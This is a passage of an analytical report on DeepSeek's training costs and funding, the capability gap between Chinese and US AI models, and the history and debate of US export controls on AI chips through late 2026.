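The lag between US and Chinese models gives a rough check. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In the table above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money and no special advantage would be about 12 months behind. At those rates, seven months of progress would make up a factor of 3.7 of the tenfold gap in money, leaving a factor of 2.7 to shortcuts or better engineering. That agrees with Epoch AI's judgement, but the result depends on the rates. If matching a given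 model gets ten times cheaper each year instead of four times, the same follower would be only about nine months behind, and shortcuts or better engineering would account for a factor of just 1.6.

### The leaders' spending

The leaders now have far more computing power than any follower. Epoch AI estimated how much five of them were using in December 2025, converting all their chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power:

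| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would make up about 0.12% of OpenAI's total. In 1.6 hours, OpenAI's chips would provide as many GPU-hours as V3's whole final run used, although nobody could train a model that way.

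OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, Epoch AI reports. That is about three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic has agreed to rent one of xAI's two large data centres in Memphis and part of the other, for up to $15 billion a year. It also signed large expansions with Amazon and Google in April 2026. Reports on Anthropic's stock-market filing gave totals for its planned spending on computing over many years. Almazora, working from a draft, gave $518 billion, and Forlini gave up to $567 billion. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace $567 billion would last about 25 years, so the company must expect to need far more computing than it uses now.

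Heavy spending on compute doesn't prove that compute keeps competitors out. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and the leading companies could be buying more than they need. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so any protection from competitors comes from their ability to pay for hardware and from contracts that reserve it.

The leading companies cannot increase their computing power faster than everyone else forever. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production allowed. Their advantage over smaller companies might then stop widening, but those companies would be competing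 for the few chips left.

### DeepSeek's need for money

DeepSeek's low cost figure inspired the claim that compute no longer keeps competitors out, so the company is a good test of it. For its first three years, DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money. By July 2026, surging computing costs had forced it to rethink its long resistance to outside investors, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*. It had just raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), and within weeks of closing that round it was looking for more money. Its valuation had risen from around $10 billion in April to about $50 billion when the round closed in June, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*.

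The autumn round was twice as large. Yicai Global cites reports of about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) and calls it the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. Registration records show that the new investors' vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 106 billion yuan, close to the reported amount raised. The investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom.

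*DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the money is meant for training, computing infrastructure and hiring, with computing power as the main priority. DeepSeek is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An unnamed analyst in the article believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters and that most leading Chinese models will have 5 to 8 trillion in 2027.

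The two rounds raised about $23 billion, over 4,000 times the cost of V3's final run. DeepSeek probably would not have given up so much of its ownership if it could stay near the leaders for $6 million a model. At the rate OpenAI has budgeted for computing in 2026, $23 billion would last less than six months. DeepSeek reportedly spent $1.64 billion on infrastructure from January to July 2026, a rate of about $2.8 billion a year, which is an eighteenth of OpenAI's budget. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's total includes equipment it will use for years.

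Some of the money is for serving users, so the amount raised is not a measure of what it costs to match a leading model. DeepSeek's prices suggest its computing capacity is tight. Franzen reports that it charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash at quiet times and double that at busy times, which encourages customers to spread out their requests. Even the higher price is about a third of the $3.48 DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro in April, although The Information also reported a price increase.

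A company with $23 billion from investors could sell below cost, so low prices alone would be weak evidence of efficiency. But DeepSeek's reported gross margin of 44.6% in the first seven months of 2026 suggests that it was covering the direct costs of its service. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and price. CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results across all seven ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

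### How far behind DeepSeek is

When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, DeepSeek put it three to six months behind the best US models. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, rating V4-Pro as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 90% |
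| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 71% | 32% |

V4-Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, but was far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, and on CAISI's own security test. CAISI is a US agency and may have an interest in showing a US lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. That difference would give GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

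Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap. Some evidence had emerged by October. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, which ranks models on a range of questions and tasks. V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for the best model, from Anthropic. The gap between the best Chinese and US models had shrunk from 15% early in the year to about 9% in May and 3% after V4.1-Flash. According to Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, DeepSeek improved the model again on 17 October, bringing it closer to the leaders.

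박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, ranked fourth on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best US model. DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity evaluation.

We can't convert a 3% gap in a score into months, and V4-Pro's results show that a model can be nearly level on public tests but far behind on others. Franzen reports that early outside evidence suggested V4.1-Flash performed well for its price rather than clearly leading in ability. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and US developers have released new models since October.

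DeepSeek seems to have come close to the leaders while spending far less on computing than OpenAI. That should worry a company that relies on its computing budget to keep cheaper rivals away from its customers. But DeepSeek did it with billions of dollars, and it has not taken the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model to top its index of overall ability since 2023 has come from the United States.

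Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, so that followers could not distil them. They could use those models to speed up their own research, and a company with more chips can run more copies of them. The leaders' real advantage could then grow without showing in public rankings, which compare released models.

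## Claims about export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the development of Chinese AI. DeepSeek's models still came close to the leading US ones, and in early 2025 both sides of the debate over these rules cited the cost of V3. Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules became strict, and that the US should tighten them further.

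### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from a Washington research institute, US officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that complied with the rules.

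The US officials who wrote the export controls had not realised that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on A100s, which slowed their connections but not their processing, and sold the result legally as the A800. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, needed only minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rules until October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, then also blocked the A800 and H800. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, including some chips that were not for AI.

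Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H800's processing speed. The US government has changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China several times since.

| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing and connection speed | Blocks the A100 and H100, but not the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits | Blocks the A800 and H800, but not the H20 |
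| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stops H20 sales |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant H20 licences | Lets H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Opens a route for chips faster than the H20 |
| November 2026 | Rules on data centres outside China | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |

BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By this measure the H20 scores about 2,400 and the H800 about 15,800. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limit for a case-by-case decision at 21,000. The H200 scores the same as the H800 and has more memory, so the government was now willing to license a better chip than the one DeepSeek had used for V3.

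Under the January rule, a seller must certify that exports will not delay orders from US customers, and may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to users in the US. An independent US laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then China's own government was the main obstacle to shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company's US licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

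Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says the company gave no reason. It also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sold, or the estimate is too high.

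### The rules in force in December 2026

- BIS will normally refuse a licence to sell China anything above the January limit, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.
- It decides case by case on the H200 and similar chips.
- It will normally refuse sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May confirms that these sales still need a licence, even though the bureau is not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025.
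- Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes must identify their end users.
- Sellers need a new licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion.

The last two come from a rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). News reports differ on when the rule took effect. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, says it took effect immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November.

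Congress may soon tighten export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would stop a president from licensing them. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed it.

### The argument that the controls failed

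Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's share price fell, argued that if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. According to the article, US companies have less reason to use chips efficiently because they can solve many problems by buying more, while Chinese engineers have to look for better methods. It predicted that once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both the computing power and the efficient methods.

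V3's design gives some support to the claim that export controls caused DeepSeek's saving, since DeepSeek put much of its engineering into coping with the H800's slow connections, which resulted from the October 2022 rules. But most of the saving over Llama 3.1 came from using fewer parameters for each token, which helps on any chip, and leading US laboratories were already training with 8-bit numbers although they had no shortage of H100s. The controls probably influenced DeepSeek's engineering, but there is little evidence that they caused most of the saving.

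Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, computing policy researchers at RAND, reject the idea that scarcity helps. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), they argue that if less computing power led to better ideas, small start-ups would be ahead of companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. This doesn't quite answer Brookings' argument, because a shortage could make engineers more inventive and still leave their company behind, with fewer chips on which to use the inventions. However, the controls would still be working if the company fell behind for that reason.

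The controls backfired only if DeepSeek's published methods help Chinese companies more than American ones, which have more chips to use them on. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that greater efficiency lets a small developer reach an existing level of ability and lets a large developer build something better with the chips it already has. They also write that Americans should be glad DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

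Nvidia's objection to the controls has less to do with V3's cost. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. On this view, a ban sends Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers, who will use the revenue to catch up. But when the US allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, so Chinese chipmakers would have had their government's support even if US chips had been freely available.

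Nvidia profits from selling more chips. Brookings receives money from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. It discloses this at the end of its article and says that donors do not influence its findings. The four companies want a say in chip policy, but it is not clear that they would gain if Chinese competitors could buy more chips.

### The argument for tighter controls

Supporters of the controls point out that V3 was a poor test of them. The 2022 rules allowed exports of the H800, which was nearly as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Lin and Heim call this a mistake that the US has since corrected. Heim and Huang date the first real restrictions to October 2023, only 14 months before DeepSeek released V3.

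Heim and Huang also expected the effects of export controls to come later. A ban on new sales doesn't remove chips from existing data centres, so it affects a Chinese company mainly when the company needs to expand or replace its machines. They wrote that in early 2025 China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while US companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands.

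The argument that the controls need more time was reasonable in early 2025 but gets harder to defend as time passes. Three years after the October 2023 rule, Chinese models were still only months behind the best US ones, and the gap on some public tests had shrunk. This doesn't prove the controls had no effect, because the US relaxed some of them, smuggling continued, and Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. But anyone who makes this argument should also say when a lack of results would count against the controls.

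Supporters' other main argument is that policymakers can learn little from a cheap final run about how many chips a company needs. DeepSeek had to run experiments to develop its methods, and Heim and Huang think the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought before the controls were crucial to those experiments. DeepSeek may have needed many more chips to develop its methods than the 2,048 it used for the final run.

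A company also needs chips to run its models for users, which is called inference. Heim and Huang estimated that inference takes 60% to 80% of AI companies' computing, somewhat more than Epoch AI's later estimate of about half for OpenAI. If Heim and Huang are right, controls do more to limit how many people and businesses can use Chinese AI than to prevent any one training run. To generate each token, a chip has to read large amounts of data from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. The H20 was weak for training, but its fast memory made it good for inference, which is why Lin and Heim wanted the US to ban it.

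Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, argued that R1 exposed weaknesses in US AI policy but did not invalidate the export controls. *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (The Diplomat, 2025) argued that controls can succeed on their own terms and still miss their strategic goal.

### Amodei's case

The most ambitious argument for controls is in the January 2025 essay in which Amodei also placed V3 near the normal cost trend. He reasoned as follows:

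1. Better AI is so valuable that companies spend any savings from efficiency on training better models.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several US companies will have that many chips. If China does too, both countries will have such AI, and China may be able to put more of it to military use.
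4. If China does not, the US and its allies will lead, and they may be able to use their AI to extend that lead.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.

V3's cost barely affects this argument, because a company that can train one model cheaply may still be unable to get a million chips. Amodei added that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. In his view, smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

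The forecast about US companies has proved partly correct. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. The fifth step looks weaker, because US controls were not the only limit on China's supply. In 2026 China could have had many more H200s if its own government had let them in.

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's chip shortage was not much worse than that of US companies. He relied on the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips and guessed that the major US companies had two to three times as many. But if 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, DeepSeek's chips had only about as much processing power as 24,500 H100s. The major US companies would then have had four to six times as much processing power as DeepSeek, and chip shortages could have influenced its work more than Amodei suggested.

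Amodei had a commercial interest in the policy, since it would limit Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The other supporters were less directly involved but not neutral. Heim researches how control of computing power can be used to govern AI, and Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, worked for three years at the US Defense Department's AI centre.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect. "Our problem has never been funding; it’s the embargo on high-end chips," he said in 2024. Heim and Huang also quote his estimate that China needed four times as much computing power for the same results, because its training methods and its use of data were each about half as efficient. Liang had a reason to stress the embargo, since it was a more flattering explanation for being behind than a lack of skill. But he was well placed to know,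 and he made these statements before V3's cost became part of the argument. By 2026 money had become a problem too, and DeepSeek raised about $23 billion.

### What $5.576 million can show

V3's cost gives a rough lower limit on the computing needed for one such run with the methods of late 2024. The figure doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek had, because a company with 50,000 chips would report the same cost for the same run as a company with 2,048.

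The most useful conclusion for policy is that export controls are unlikely to prevent a training run of this size. At $40,000 per chip, V3's 2,048-chip cluster would cost about $82 million. CSIS's Allen told Congress that The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. A single deal of that size could supply more chips than V3's cluster used, even at a substantial black-market markup.

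Stricter rules in 2022 would have made V3 harder to train but probably not impossible. With the slower H20, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 chips to finish in the same time, or more than a year to finish with 2,048 chips. The H20's faster connections might have reduced either figure somewhat. Nvidia would have needed to design such a chip sooner.

The critics are right that a ban on the best chips could not keep a company like DeepSeek from training a good model. But the cost of one training run can't show that the controls failed to limit how many experiments DeepSeek could try, how large its biggest models could be or how many users it could serve. Those are the effects that Amodei, Heim and others expected.

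### How DeepSeek got its chips

The legality of DeepSeek's hardware depends on the type of chip and when the company got it.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China | Evidence that DeepSeek had it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | High-Flyer's purchase; experiments described in the R1 paper |
| H800 | Until autumn 2023 | V3 and R1 papers |
| H20 | Until April 2025, then with a licence | SemiAnalysis estimate |
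| H100 | Never | SemiAnalysis estimate; Chinese press reports |

There is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques are most useful on chips with slow connections. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to develop them. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods would achieve the reported efficiency on them. The researchers found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. They added that it is hard to work out from a finished model which chips its developer used, so this lack of evidence does little to show that DeepSeek complied.

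The H100s are the main reason for suspicion. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 of them, an estimate that CSIS describes as based on anonymous industry sources. Some Chinese media claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, although its paper lists 512 H800s. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law.

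Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. That is probably true of any H100s in its own data centres in China. But SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to H100s, and Heim and Huang note that it could also use foreign cloud providers, which the controls did not cover at the time. DeepSeek could therefore have rented some of the H100s legally in other countries.

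Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant". DeepSeek reported in its papers that it trained V3 and R1 on H800s and used A100s for some earlier experiments. Neither company is a neutral source. Nvidia, for example, would face awkward questions about its customers if DeepSeek had used banned chips.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a much harsher view in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), which said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the US now restricted. Those restricted chips included the H800, which was legal to sell until 2023, and the H20, which was legal until April 2025, so the statement doesn't establish that DeepSeek bought its chips illegally, though readers could easily take it that way. Only the H100s would point clearly to a violation, and the public evidence for those was an outside estimate. The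 University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) offers the more cautious explanation that DeepSeek used gaps and delays in the rules to get the hardware it needed.

There is much stronger evidence that smuggling in general is widespread. According to CSIS, there was almost no demand for smuggled chips while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s legally, but large networks were smuggling H100s by early 2024. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines to fool inspectors.

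US authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal inquiry. Johnson reports that Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. If a tenth of those chips had gone to China, their value would have exceeded the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide. But the case does not show that DeepSeek received any of them.

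### Chip shortages and V4

DeepSeek has clearly been short of chips, since it made a price cut for V4-Pro depend on Huawei's production. But this shortage is weaker evidence for the effect of US controls than Liang's complaint in 2024, because by 2026 chip rents were rising worldwide and Beijing was restricting H200 imports. AsiaOne reports that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s.

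V4 could be important evidence about Chinese chips, but DeepSeek hasn't made clear which chips it used to train the model. The company may have used only Nvidia chips, or Huawei's for part of the work. V4 can run on Huawei's chips, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek trained it on them. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, while a small group can run a finished model.

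At V3's training speed, pre-training V4-Pro would take 33 days on 10,000 H800s, or about 73 days on 30,000 H20s. If SemiAnalysis's estimate was right, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on chips it already had or had ordered by January 2025. V4 is therefore not proof that DeepSeek used smuggled chips, or that Huawei's chips are good enough to train a leading model.

Forecasts for Huawei differed widely. Lin and Heim thought it was falling further behind, because its 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the leading chipmakers were tripling performance with each generation. CSIS was more worried about how many chips China could make. Allen expected Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, to reach 50,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025. That would be enough for millions of Huawei AI chips a year, though SMIC also had to make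 chips for phones, laptops and other customers. Allen thought that moving all of DeepSeek's work from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would take several years. A year later, DeepSeek's V4 could run on Huawei chips, but that is only part of such a move.

### The figure in hearings and decisions

Most of these arguments come from commentary. The clearest use of the exact figure in Congress is in *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony for a House science committee hearing on 8 April 2025. Allen gave the GPU-hours, the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour and the $5.576 million total. He said it was unfair to compare that total with the hundreds of millions that US companies were said to need, because it left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He also said it left out post-training, but this is a small mistake, as DeepSeek included 5,000 GPU-hours for that.

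Allen, an outside expert, used the figure to warn against a common conclusion. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that advanced AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips. He asked Congress to give BIS more money, skilled staff and enforcement agents.

At his January 2025 confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek had built its models very cheaply and accused it of evading export controls to buy Nvidia chips. He treated the claimed low cost as a reason to enforce the controls more strictly. Brookings drew the opposite conclusion from it that same week.

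The $5.576 million figure is harder to connect to an actual decision. The US wrote its 2022 and 2023 rules before V3 existed, and published the AI Diffusion Rule less than three weeks after the V3 paper, too soon for the paper to have influenced it much. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 did follow calls for a ban from Amodei, Lin and Heim, all of whom had discussed V3's cost. But they wanted the ban because the H20 was good at inference, which the figure does not cover.

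BIS explained its January 2026 rule in terms of chip supply, factory capacity and security, and did not mention DeepSeek or training costs. AsiaOne reports that President Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that the January decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. BIS said the November 2026 rule was needed to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The rule came days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.
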